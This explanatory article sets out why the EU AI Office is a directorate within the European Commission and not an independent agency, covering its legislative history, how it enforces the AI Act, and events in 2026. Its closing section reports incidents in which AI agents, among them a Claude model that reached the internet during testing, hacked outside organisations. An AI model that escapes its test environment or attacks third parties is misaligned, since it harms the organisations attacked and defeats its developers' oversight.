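# The misconception that the EU AI Office is an independent agency

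## The independent office that Parliament proposed in 2023

The European AI Office carries out the European Commission's tasks under the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It is part of a Commission department, DG CNECT, and has no legal personality of its own. News reports and commentary often mistakenly call it a new EU agency or an independent regulator.

The mistake appears in well-informed publications. On 27 February 2024, *European Commission launches artificial intelligence office to enforce new rules* (Greenacre, 2024), in the research-policy publication Science|Business, said that the Commission had put itself forward "to house the new agency". The article's next paragraph correctly places the Office in DG CNECT, with a staff of around 100. On 16 February 2026, while governments were negotiating changes to the Act, Creatives Unite's *EU Moves to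 Strengthen AI Watchdog While Curbing Its Powers* (2026) called the Office the bloc's "central artificial intelligence regulator".

"Regulator" is the easiest of these words to defend. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to evaluate AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their makers. The Office does that work. The word misleads only readers who take it to mean a body separate from the Commission. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, described the Office as part of the Commission in October 2026, when she said, "Our AI Office has started enforcing these rules" (quoted from Euronews in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026).

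### The Commission, its departments and EU agencies

The European Commission is the EU's executive, which proposes EU laws and enforces some of them. Its leaders are a president and one commissioner from each of the other member states. Its civil servants work in departments called directorates-general, each with its own policy field. DG CNECT (also written DG CONNECT) covers communications networks, content and technology. A directorate-general is not a separate legal entity. If its staff prepare a formal decision against a company, the Commission adopts it, and a company that objects has to sue the Commission.

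An EU agency is a separate body under EU law, with its own legal personality, director, management board and budget. Legal personality is the capacity to hold rights and duties, sign contracts, and sue or be sued in one's own name. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the Fundamental Rights Agency both have it. Legal personality doesn't guarantee independence, which depends on factors such as who appoints the director, who votes on the budget and who may give instructions.

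The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, bans a few practices, such as social scoring. It puts detailed duties on "high-risk" AI systems in fields like hiring and education, and sets separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and include the models behind chatbots. A law of this kind starts with a Commission proposal. The elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, each adopt a position. The three institutions then negotiate a common text in meetings called trilogues. The AI Act therefore existed in several competing versions before 2024, and the central body differed considerably between them.

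### From a board to an office

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 did not include an AI Office. That text, which the European Parliament (2024) printed alongside its own amendments, left enforcement to the member states. Each country would designate national authorities and pick one as its supervisory authority. That authority would also act as market surveillance authority, checking whether AI systems on the market complied with the law, unless the country had reasons to split the two roles.

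A European Artificial Intelligence Board would bring the national supervisors together with the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. The Board would give the Commission "advice and assistance". The Commission would convene and chair the Board, write its agenda and supply its support staff. The Board would also need the Commission's consent to adopt its rules of procedure.

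Parliament's two rapporteurs, the members who steered the bill, were the social democrat Brando Benifei and the liberal Dragoș Tudorache. In the week of 31 October 2022, some months before Parliament's vote, they circulated amendments that replaced the Board with an AI Office, according to *Highlights from the Past Week*, a newsletter from the German internet industry association eco. Euractiv, a Brussels news outlet that had seen the draft, described the new body as "a little short of a new EU agency" in a report that PYMNTS republished. The office would have its own legal personality, funding and staff.

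The aim was to streamline enforcement and settle disputes over who should handle cross-border cases. Under the first draft, if national authorities seriously disagreed, the Office would have three months to issue a binding decision on which of them was competent.

Conservative members had already resisted an AI agency on budgetary grounds. When the political groups' negotiators met on 9 November 2022, they broadly backed an "independent" Office. But the centre-right EPP group and part of the liberal Renew group repeated that they did not want an agency in the strict sense, according to the next issue of eco's *Highlights from the Past Week*. The Council's common position, which Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #19* (2022) summarised in December, instead kept and strengthened the Board.

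Bertuzzi (2023), in *AI Act*, reported for Euractiv that the rapporteurs' new draft of 24 February 2023 had "significantly downsized" the role they had proposed for the Office, possibly because of worries about resources. The Office would now support joint investigations. In the most serious cases of non-compliance, the Commission would now settle disagreements between authorities with a binding decision, rather than the Office. The same draft left that role with the Office where an AI system complied with the rules but still posed a severe risk. Bertuzzi attributed the inconsistency to the political negotiations.

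### The text of 14 June 2023

Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Its amendments would have made the Office "an independent body of the Union", with legal personality, a seat in Brussels, and enough money and staff for its tasks.

A management board would run the office. The supervisory authority of each member state would have one seat and one vote. The Commission, the European Data Protection Supervisor, ENISA and the Fundamental Rights Agency would each have a seat but no vote. The board would elect its chair from among the voting members, adopt the budget, and appoint and remove the executive director. Under the 2021 proposal, by contrast, the Commission would have chaired the meetings and written the agenda.

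The executive director would "neither seek nor take instructions from any government or from any other body", subject to the powers of the management board and the EU institutions. The Office would answer to Parliament and the Council, and the director would have to appear before either on request. The EU's rules on public access to documents would apply to the Office's files.

The proposed Office would have been very independent of the Commission but much less independent of the member states. The preamble to Parliament's text referred to "full independence", then in the next sentence gave the member states "strategic direction and control" through the management board. *European Parliament Adopts Negotiating Mandate On European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), by the law firm K&L Gates, mentions both. National regulators would have run the Office together, and Parliament's text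 required them to act independently too.

The proposed Office had a director, a management board, a budget and legal personality, which together define an EU agency. Parliament nevertheless avoided the word, and added in the preamble that the EU should consider creating "an AI agency" if the Office proved insufficient. Given what the EPP and part of Renew had said in November, this looks like a compromise over the label that let opponents of an agency vote for an office while supporters could still seek an agency later. Parliament gave no reason for the choice in the amendments.

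The Office's tasks filled a list of nineteen points, several of them overlapping. Grouped by subject, they were:

- **Advice.** The Office would support the member states, national authorities and the Commission in applying the Act. It would issue opinions on technical standards, guidelines, codes of conduct and possible revisions of the law, and recommend changes to the lists of banned practices and high-risk systems.
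- **Coordination between countries.** It would mediate in serious disagreements between authorities, coordinate joint investigations, maintain a pool of experts, help with regulatory sandboxes (supervised settings for testing new AI systems) and cooperate with authorities outside the EU.
- **Monitoring.** It would monitor and ensure consistent application of the Act, without encroaching on the national authorities' tasks, and publish an annual report that included a review of serious incidents.
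- **Foundation models.** This was the term in Parliament's text for large models with many possible uses. The Office would monitor them, hold regular talks with their developers about compliance, define what counts as a "large training run" and keep a record of known ones.
- **Outreach.** It would consult its advisory forum of companies, civil society and academics every quarter, explain the law to the public and promote AI literacy.

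Nearly all of this is coordination and advice. The foundation-model tasks come closest to supervision, but they are limited to monitoring, dialogue and guidance. The binding decision on competence in the 2022 draft had been reduced to mediation. None of the listed tasks would have let the Office fine a company or order a product off the market. Parliament gave those powers to a single supervisory authority in each country, which would act as the market surveillance authority. Brookings' *Key enforcement issues of the AI Act should lead EU trilogue debate*, a commentary written soon after the vote, described the Office as "a proposed advisory and coordination body".

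### What survived the December 2023 agreement

The trilogues ran through the second half of 2023. IAPP's *European Parliament tackles governance angle of proposed AI Act* (2023), citing Euractiv, reported that by 21 November a compromise included both an AI Office and an AI Board. The office would oversee enforcement, with the member states carrying out its tasks, and the board would ensure consistent application of the Act. The negotiators reached political agreement on 8 December.

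The December agreement left many provisions on governance and enforcement open, and officials from the three institutions worked through them in technical meetings in January 2024, according to Bird & Bird's *AI Act on track to be formally adopted*. It is therefore safer to compare Parliament's text with the finished Act than to attribute every change to the December agreement.

| | Commission proposal, 2021 | Parliament's position, 2023 | Final AI Act, 2024 |
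|---|---|---|---|
| Central body | AI Board | AI Office | AI Office and AI Board |
| Legal form of the Office | No Office | Independent body with legal personality | Part of the Commission |
| Commission's role | Chair of the Board | Non-voting seat on the management board | The Office acts as the Commission |
| National authorities' role at EU level | Members of the Board | Voting members of the management board | Member states' representatives on the Board |

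Parliament kept the name and the principle that an EU-level body should help apply the Act. Greenacre wrote that the Office "embodies the European Parliament's idea" of EU-level governance. An advisory forum for outside interests also survived, as did the Board from the Commission's and the Council's versions. ICAEW's *European Union launches new AI office* (2024) explains that the Board now consists of member states' representatives and works beside the Office.

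The final Act dropped the independent body that Parliament had proposed, along with its legal personality, its management board and its director free from instructions. It defines the AI Office as "the Commission's function" of helping to implement and supervise the rules, as quoted on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 148* page. Every reference to the Office counts as a reference to the Commission.

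The AI Office has less autonomy than the one Parliament proposed, but more power. It can draw on the Commission's power to fine the developers of large models, whereas Parliament's version could have talked to those developers and written reports about them.

Parliament's abandoned text may explain why people still speak of an independent agency, but this is only a plausible guess, because no source traces today's wording back to it. The wording was certainly in use early. *The case for an EU AI Agency*, a late 2022 opinion from DIGITAL SME, an association of small technology firms, used "AI Office" and "AI Agency" interchangeably, and Euractiv's first report on the rapporteurs' draft also used "the AI agency". That usage was nearly accurate at the time. The name "AI Office" then went to a body with a different legal form, and anyone who had followed the debate in 2022 and 2023 could easily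 have kept the old description.

Some of the confusion surely also comes from wording and timing. In everyday English, "agency" can mean almost any public body, and the word "Office" doesn't show whether a body is formally an EU agency. The European Union Intellectual Property Office, for example, is one. The EU's Official Journal published Parliament's amendments, including the phrase "independent body of the Union", on 23 January 2024, and the European Commission adopted its decision setting up the actual Office the next day.

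## How the Office was set up inside the Commission in 2024

The Commission created the AI Office before the AI Act was law. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) took effect on 21 February, and the finished Act appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July. Thierry Breton, then the commissioner for the internal market, signed the nine-article decision. According to its preamble, preparations for the Act had to start as soon as possible.

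Setting up an agency such as ENISA requires a regulation from Parliament and the Council. The Commission set up the AI Office by its own decision, without anyone else's vote, because it was only arranging its own staff. It also kept the option of revising that decision once the Act was law.

### The decision of 24 January

Article 1 has two sentences. The first establishes the Office, and the second makes it "part of the administrative structure" of DG CNECT.

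According to recitals 6 and 7 in the preamble, the Office is subject to DG CNECT's annual management plan, which sets out the department's objectives and planned work for the year. The Office must also follow "Commission internal processes". For a draft decision, these normally include comments from the Commission's Legal Service and from other departments with an interest in the subject. ENISA, by contrast, has its own work programme, which its management board adopts.

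The article headings also place the Office inside the Commission and EU agencies outside it. Article 5, on working with other directorates-general, is headed "Cross-sectoral cooperation within the Commission", while Article 6, which covers EU agencies, is headed "Inter-institutional cooperation".

Under Article 8, the Office's permanent officials are people whom DG CNECT had already assigned to this work or moved from elsewhere in the department. The administrative budget of the Digital Europe Programme, an EU funding programme for digital technology, pays the Office's temporary and contract staff, and the programme's money for artificial intelligence covers its operating costs. The decision gives the Office no budget of its own. The Office also does not hire in its own name. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2024), a recruitment notice from that December,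 lists DG CNECT as the department looking for legal officers.

### Footnote 6 and the word "Office"

A footnote to the phrase "Commission internal processes" adds that the Office "is not a European Office within the meaning of the Financial Regulation". The Office isn't an EU agency either, but that is a separate point, and the two are easy to confuse.

In the Financial Regulation, which sets the EU's budget rules, "European office" is a technical term for an administrative structure that the Commission sets up, alone or with other EU institutions, for tasks that cut across departments. Examples are the Publications Office and the anti-fraud office, OLAF. These offices belong to the Commission and have no legal personality, so they aren't agencies either, but each has its own annex in the Commission's budget. Under footnote 6, the AI Office lacks even this separate status and is an ordinary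 part of DG CNECT for budget purposes.

OLAF also shows that a Commission service can have some legal protection from the Commission itself. EU legislation forbids OLAF's director-general from seeking or taking instructions on investigations. The 2024 decision has no comparable rule for the head of the AI Office.

The AI Office is a directorate of the Commission, though its title is unusually prominent for one. The EU Intellectual Property Office, by contrast, is a full agency, so a company that loses a trade mark case there sues the agency itself.

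### The Office in the AI Act

The Act followed in the summer of 2024 and kept the Commission's arrangement. Article 3(47) defines every reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission, and cites the January decision for the details.

A reader who skips the definition of the AI Office can easily mistake it for a free-standing regulator. For instance, the passage on the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 164* page describes how the Office should be able to investigate possible infringements, demand documents, evaluate models and bring in independent experts. Under the definition, all of these powers belong to the Commission.

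Article 64, which covers the Office itself, requires the Commission to develop the EU's expertise in AI "through the AI Office" and the member states to make the Office's tasks easier, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 64* page. A paragraph added since the 2024 version also provides for adequate resources for the Office, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the Office still depends on the EU's yearly budget.

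Article 88 of the Act gives the Commission the exclusive power to supervise and enforce the rules for providers of general-purpose AI models, and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. Article 3(47) treats references to the Office as references to the Commission, so read literally, the Commission must entrust the work to itself. The sensible reading is that the Commission holds the legal power and the Office's staff should do the work.

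Article 88 also preserves the Commission's freedom to organise itself. The Commission could presumably move the Office to another department, or split it, without asking Parliament and the Council to amend the Act. Turning the Office into an agency like ENISA would take new legislation.

### How a directorate became the Office

On 29 May 2024 the Commission announced the Office again, in a press release titled *Commission establishes AI Office to strengthen EU leadership* (2024). The Office had legally existed since February, and the Commission was now announcing a new organisation chart.

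DG CNECT already had a directorate for AI and digital industry, Directorate A, led by Lucilla Sioli, a Commission official since 1997. Table.Media's *AI Office* (2024) reported that the Commission was restructuring this "former Department A" into the AI Office. Sioli stayed in charge when the changes took effect on 16 June.

Press reports described the Office differently. Kroet (2024), in *AI Office set-up announced, Lucilla Sioli to be in charge*, called it "a restructuring of an existing unit" and said it would have five departments, each under a director. Stieffatre, in *European Commission unveils AI Office to coordinate policy on artificial intelligence*, called it a "new body" with five units.

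"Unit" is a reasonable everyday word for the Office, but it has a narrower meaning in the Commission. A directorate-general consists of directorates, each led by a director, and each directorate consists of units, each led by a head of unit. The Office is a directorate, so calling it a unit places it one level too low. In the EU Matrix staff directory, CNECT is the code for the directorate-general, CNECT.A for the AI Office, and CNECT.A.2 for the Office's regulation and compliance unit. Stieffatre's "five units" correctly describes the Office's internal structure. Calling the Office an agency is a larger error because it places the Office outside the Commission.

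The first heads of unit came largely from inside the Commission. According to Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024), Kilian Gross, who had coordinated AI policy at DG CNECT, became head of the regulation unit. Cécile Huet became head of AI and robotics, Martin Bailey of the unit for AI's benefits to society, and Małgorzata Nikowska of innovation and policy coordination. The AI safety unit did not yet have a head.

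The Office now has six units, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office* page:

- Excellence in AI and Robotics
- Regulation and Compliance
- AI Safety
- AI Innovation and Policy Coordination
- AI for Societal Good
- AI in Health and Life Science, which was not among the original five

It also has an adviser for international affairs and a lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, whose appointment the Commission announced in August 2026.

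Sioli still appears as the Office's director in the most recent listings, including a 2026 version of the Wikipedia article *Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology*. Above her are Roberto Viola, DG CNECT's director-general since 2015, and Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reported that Virkkunen replied when Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, asked how many officials were working on advanced models.

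The Commission also reorganises the Office's teams and reassigns its staff, as it does elsewhere. *EU Commission remaps digital department to bolster platform, cyber, AI teams* (Bertuzzi, 2025) described a restructuring of all of DG CNECT, the Office's department, from 1 July 2025. That November the Commission gave Gross, by then the Office's deputy director, a director's post elsewhere in DG CNECT, according to MLex's *Kilian Gross named director for emerging digital technologies at EU Commission* (2025).

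### The Office beside a real agency

ENISA makes a useful comparison because it also works on digital policy. It dates from 2004, and its present founding act is from 2019.

| | AI Office | ENISA |
|---|---|---|
| Founding act | Commission decision of 24 January 2024 | Regulation (EU) 2019/881 of Parliament and the Council |
| Legal personality | None of its own | Yes |
| Who appoints the head | The Commission | ENISA's management board, from a Commission shortlist |
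| Budget | Part of DG CNECT's resources and the Digital Europe Programme | Its own budget, mostly from an EU contribution |
| Who signs decisions | A commissioner or authorised official, for the Commission | Its executive director or the chair of its management board, for ENISA |

The Commission has two votes on ENISA's management board, where each member state has one, and it draws up the shortlist for executive director. But it can't simply overrule the board or reassign the director to another job.

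ENISA, for all its separateness, mainly advises, coordinates and supports. It has no power to fine a technology company.

### The path of a fine

A small software firm might build a tool for insurers on a large developer's general-purpose model. The Act requires the developer to give such customers certain technical information. If the developer refuses, Article 89 gives the firm, which the Act calls a "downstream provider", the right to complain.

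The firm sends its complaint to the AI Office, which has a dedicated channel for this, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Office's general complaint tool is for AI systems under its supervision, so it wouldn't suit a complaint about the model itself. People who work with the developer could use a separate whistleblower tool. The Office's staff assess submissions and choose which to pursue. A warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts or a newspaper story could also prompt them to look into a model without a complaint.

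The staff would probably talk to the developer first. They had already held what the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" with model providers before the Commission's enforcement powers began to apply in August 2026. If that didn't help, they could prepare a formal request for documents or for access to the model.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which Commission president Ursula von der Leyen signed in July 2026, sets out the detailed procedure from this point and assigns the steps to "the Commission" throughout. A decision demanding access to a model is a Commission decision, even if the people running the tests work in the Office's safety unit. Access can include the source code and the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the testers are doing.

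All of this can happen before the Commission opens formal proceedings, so a reported "investigation" can still be far from a fine. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. It was unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment.

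If the evidence against the developer in the hypothetical case looks strong enough, the Commission opens proceedings. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, it can act earlier on an apparent infringement and order interim measures, including keeping the model off the market.

The next document is a set of preliminary findings. The Office's staff would draft it, since the 2024 decision tasks them with helping to prepare Commission decisions, and the Commission would send it to the developer. The developer then has at least 21 days to reply in writing, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes, and can ask to see the Commission's file. The developer itself receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with business secrets redacted, while a few named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the evidence unredacted.

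Under the regulation, none of them can see the internal papers of the Commission, the AI Board, the scientific panel, the advisory forum or the national authorities. The AI Office is not listed, presumably because its papers are the Commission's papers.

After reading the reply, the Office's staff can recommend dropping the case or prepare a draft fine, but the Commission makes the decision. Before closing a case that began with a downstream provider's complaint, the Commission must hear the complainant. It generally has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time in court.

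According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, a fine may not exceed 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum would be €600 million for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million for any developer with a turnover below €500 million. When setting a fine, the Commission has to weigh the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, along with any commitments the company has made. It must also find that the company acted intentionally or negligently.

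In competition cases, the commissioners adopt large fines together. They would probably adopt a fine under the AI Act the same way, though the Commission's internal rules let it delegate more routine decisions to a single commissioner or a senior official. Neither Sioli nor the member states' representatives on the AI Board can vote on the fine. The Board only receives information about it "as appropriate".

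The developer can then go to the Court of Justice of the European Union, where a company's case normally starts in the General Court, the lower of its two courts. Article 101 gives the EU judges "unlimited jurisdiction" over the fine, so they can cancel, reduce or increase it. The defendant would be the Commission, not the AI Office.

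## Who enforces the AI Act since August 2026

Only the provider of a general-purpose AI model can receive a fine of this kind. Most companies with duties under the AI Act make or use AI systems, the products built around models, and national authorities supervise most of those companies. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026), published on 2 August, described the new rules on models as "making Brussels the world's top AI regulator". That is fair for models, but a Finnish firm that sells exam-marking software built on another company's model would deal with the authorities in Finland.

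### How the Act divides the work

The current division of enforcement comes from the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act with effect from 27 July 2026. The Act's new Article 75(1) makes the AI Office "exclusively competent" for certain AI systems, in addition to the models the Commission already supervised under Article 88.

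| Subject | Enforcer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI models | The Commission, through the AI Office | The model behind a chatbot |
| AI systems from the same company or corporate group as their model, with four exceptions | The AI Office | The model maker's own chatbot |
| AI systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine | The AI Office | An assistant inside a social network |
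| Other AI systems, and most deployers | National market surveillance authorities | Recruitment software from an independent firm, and the employers that use it |
| AI systems that EU institutions supply or use | The European Data Protection Supervisor | A translation tool in a Commission department |

The European Data Protection Supervisor, rather than the Commission itself, supervises the Commission's use of AI and can fine EU institutions under certain conditions, according to the Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* page.

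The 2024 version of Article 75 already gave the Office powers over systems whose provider had also developed the model. The Omnibus made those powers exclusive and extended them to companies in the same group and to the very large platforms and search engines that the Commission designates under the Digital Services Act. Its preamble gives coherence as the main reason, since the Commission already supervises the models and the platforms and it makes sense for the same institution to supervise the AI systems that go with them.

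The four exceptions leave these systems with national authorities, even if one company made both model and system:

- systems related to products under the EU product laws in the Act's Annex I, such as medical devices and toys
- safety components of critical infrastructure, such as road traffic and the supply of water, gas and electricity
- systems provided by law enforcement authorities, border authorities and financial institutions, "insofar as" they fall under Article 74(6)
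- high-risk systems for the administration of justice, such as tools that help judges to research and interpret the law

The third exception is awkwardly drafted because Article 74(6) deals only with financial institutions, so it's unclear how the condition applies to the police and border authorities. The fourth is narrower than it looks. It excludes systems for influencing elections, which are in the same entry in the Act's list of high-risk uses but stay with the Office.

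In the legal text, the four exceptions apply only to AI systems made by the same provider as their underlying model. The Office remains responsible for any system built into a very large platform or search engine. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, a summary from a digital-policy project, presents the exceptions as applying to both groups.

The exceptions look like concessions to national governments in return for centralising the rest of enforcement. The headline of Creatives Unite's February article already mentioned both the centralisation and the exceptions. The regulation does not record which governments asked for which exception. The preamble justifies the exceptions by citing areas with "specific sectoral supervision", and several of these (policing, borders, courts) are areas where governments usually resist outside control. National authorities also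 kept supervision of nearly all deployers, who far outnumber the companies that build models.

### Which duties apply now

The Act's duties start on different dates, and the Omnibus moved some of the most important ones.

| Date | Duties |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans, including social scoring and most emotion recognition at work |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of model providers, which the Commission has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026 |
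| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to an AI system and labelling deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | A ninth ban, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment, education and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

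The high-risk rules for recruitment and similar uses were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus's preamble attributes the delay to missing technical standards and to member states that had not set up their authorities in time.

Some older products have extra time. Providers whose systems were generating text, images, audio or video on the EU market before August 2026 had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to the output. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

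### A chatbot, a recruitment tool and an employer

When a company trains a model and sells a chatbot that runs on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the Commission supervises the model under Article 88 and the chatbot under Article 75(1), so the Office's staff handle both. A user who thinks the chatbot fails to identify itself as AI can complain to the Office. But if the company turned the same technology into a medical device, the first exception would apply and a national authority would supervise the device.

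An independent software firm might use the company's model to build a tool that sorts job applications, which the European Commission's overview of the Act lists as a high-risk use. Because the firm is the tool's provider but had no part in making the model, a national authority supervises the tool and the Commission supervises the model.

Most of the firm's duties, including risk management, data quality and technical documentation, apply only from 2 December 2027. Even then, a version already on the market would come under the high-risk rules only after a significant change to its design. This could matter a good deal for software that employers buy once and keep for years, but less for a product the firm keeps rebuilding.

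The national authority may suspect that the model is at fault, for instance that the tool ranks women lower because of something the model learned in training. Under Article 75(3), which the Omnibus did not change, an authority that can't get the necessary information about the model can ask the AI Office to obtain it. The Office then has up to 30 days to pass on what it considers relevant.

A change of ownership can change who supervises the tool. If the model's developer bought the software firm, the two would belong to the same group and the AI Office would take over supervision. The same would happen if the tool became part of LinkedIn, which the Commission has designated as a very large online platform.

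The employer that uses the tool to choose whom to interview is a deployer. Its main duties, such as having trained people oversee the tool and informing workers about it, also don't apply until December 2027. A national authority will enforce them. Even if the employer had bought the tool directly from the model's developer, which the Office would supervise, the national authority would still supervise the employer. The Office supervises a deployer only if that deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's group. The employer already has some duties, such as not using AI to infer its employees' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

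### How the Office and national authorities work together

Exclusive competence means a national authority can't open its own case against the maker of the chatbot, but under Article 75(2a) it can ask the Office to act. The authority needs "well-founded and sufficient reasons" to suspect an infringement, and its request has to name the company, describe the facts and identify the rules at issue.

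The request goes through the country's single point of contact, the authority each member state picks to deal with the Commission and other countries. The Office must take "utmost account" of the request and reply within four months, saying either that it will use its powers or why it won't. If it takes the case, it must report major developments and the outcome to the single point of contact. If it refuses, the national authority has no right to take over the case.

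Once the Office suspects an infringement, Article 75a gives it two ways to request information. A company may ignore a "simple request", though it risks a fine if it answers with false or misleading information. A request by formal decision is binding. In both cases, the Office sends a copy to the authority in the country where the company or its legal representative is based. For the large American developers, that country will presumably often be Ireland.

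The Office's officials can also inspect a company's premises in the EU. They can examine and copy records, question staff and seal rooms, but they have to inform the national authority beforehand. If the company obstructs them, the national authority must help the officials, with the police if necessary. The Office can also ask a national authority to inspect a company on its behalf, whose officials then work under their own country's law.

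Some countries require a judge's permission for an inspection. The judge may check that the planned measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, and may ask the Office why it suspects an infringement and how serious the infringement would be. But the judge cannot demand the case file or decide whether the inspection is necessary. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can review the legality of the Office's decision. The Commission's inspections in competition cases work in much the same way.

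Before the Office bans or restricts a system on a national market, or orders its withdrawal or recall, it must notify that country's authority, which cannot veto the decision. The Office depends more on national authorities when an investigation involves a public body's data or AI system, because the relevant authority then has to assist.

Providers of high-risk systems under the Office's supervision must report serious incidents to the Office, which passes the information to the authority in the provider's country.

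A provider can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover if its AI system breaks one of the Act's bans, compared with up to 3% for breaking the rules on models. The fines go to the EU budget.

### "Decisions of the AI Office"

Articles 75 to 75d make the Office look even more like a separate body than the 2024 text did. Article 75c lets the Court of Justice review "decisions of the AI Office" on fines. Other provisions mention the Office's officials, its file and its internal documents. According to the preamble, the Commission departments that enforce the Digital Services Act may ask for the Office's opinion, as if it were an outside body.

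*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the Omnibus left the definition of the AI Office in Article 3(47) unchanged. A "decision of the AI Office" is therefore still a Commission decision. In the Article 3 definitions, the Omnibus only rewrote "safety component" and added two categories of smaller company.

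One of the new paragraphs switches between the two names. Article 75(1e) makes the AI Office responsible for checking certain high-risk systems before they go on sale. Two sentences later, it says "the Commission" must entrust those checks to outside testing bodies, which act on the Commission's behalf. The most likely reason for the wording is convenience. The new articles adapt powers from the EU's general law on market surveillance, which was written for separate national authorities, and "the AI Office" can easily replace references to those authorities in the text.

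### The missing national authorities

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name at least one market surveillance authority and one notifying authority, which approves and monitors the bodies that test high-risk systems before sale. In its country-by-country overview of 17 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute listed nine states that had named both, twelve that had named one or were still working on proposals, and six (Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece) that had named neither.

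Germany was then among the twelve, with a bill still before parliament. Techkoll's *Tysk lag om AI-förordningen gäller från 29 juli, Bundesnetzagentur får central roll* (2026), citing a press release from the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, reports that the law took effect on 29 July and gave the agency a central role. The bill gave the agency both functions, so if the law did too, the count is now at least ten.

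Other counts are lower because they measure different things. Cullen International's *Status of national AI laws across Europe* (2026) found in June that only four of the 21 states it surveyed (Denmark, Finland, Italy and Slovenia) had a national AI law in force. Hungary and Ireland, for example, had named their authorities by decree or ministerial order. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found in March that the Commission's list of single points of contact had only eight entries. The Commission's page showed three of the eight as still awaiting final adoption at national level.

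Sources also conflict on Denmark. The Future of Life Institute counts it among the nine, under a 2025 law that named the Danish Agency for Digital Government as the lead authority. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), a Danish newspaper article of 6 August, reported that the country had not yet named a national supervisor. The two sources may be referring to different duties, since B.T. was writing about the transparency rules that had just begun to apply.

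National arrangements differ a lot. Cyprus gave every role to its Commissioner of Communications. Ireland has designated 15 existing bodies as market surveillance authorities and planned a National AI Office to coordinate them, which could be confused with the European AI Office because of its name. Spain has an AI agency, the Spanish Artificial Intelligence Supervisory Agency, established in 2023.

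The missing market surveillance authorities matter more for the duties that already apply than for the postponed ones. If a firm's chatbot doesn't identify itself as AI in a country without such an authority, the Office can't step in, because the firm didn't make the model. That country also has no authority that could send the Office a reasoned request about another firm's chatbot. The Commission can take a member state that is late to court, but infringement cases commonly last years.

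### Enforcement from August to December 2026

The Commission first used its new powers over AI models on 24 August 2026, three weeks after they began to apply. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission was demanding information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but she didn't name the companies (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

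Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, describes the requests in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests were titled "Simple request for information". Providers of the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", received extra questions about their duties to assess and reduce that risk. Mätzler found the Office's approach before August "very cooperative" and read the requests as a sign that it now expected providers to have their documents ready.

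In October the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further requests about AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reported that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission wanted more detail, including whether the agents had attacked any EU-based organisation.

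October reports, including *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), described an investigation, although the Commission had not formally opened one. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. The situation was unchanged in Stanciuc's article of 6 December.

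A formal case would have to address the Act's research exemption. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market, but not "testing in real world conditions". The companies can argue that the hacks happened during internal tests. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment, but legal experts had already questioned that reading in October.

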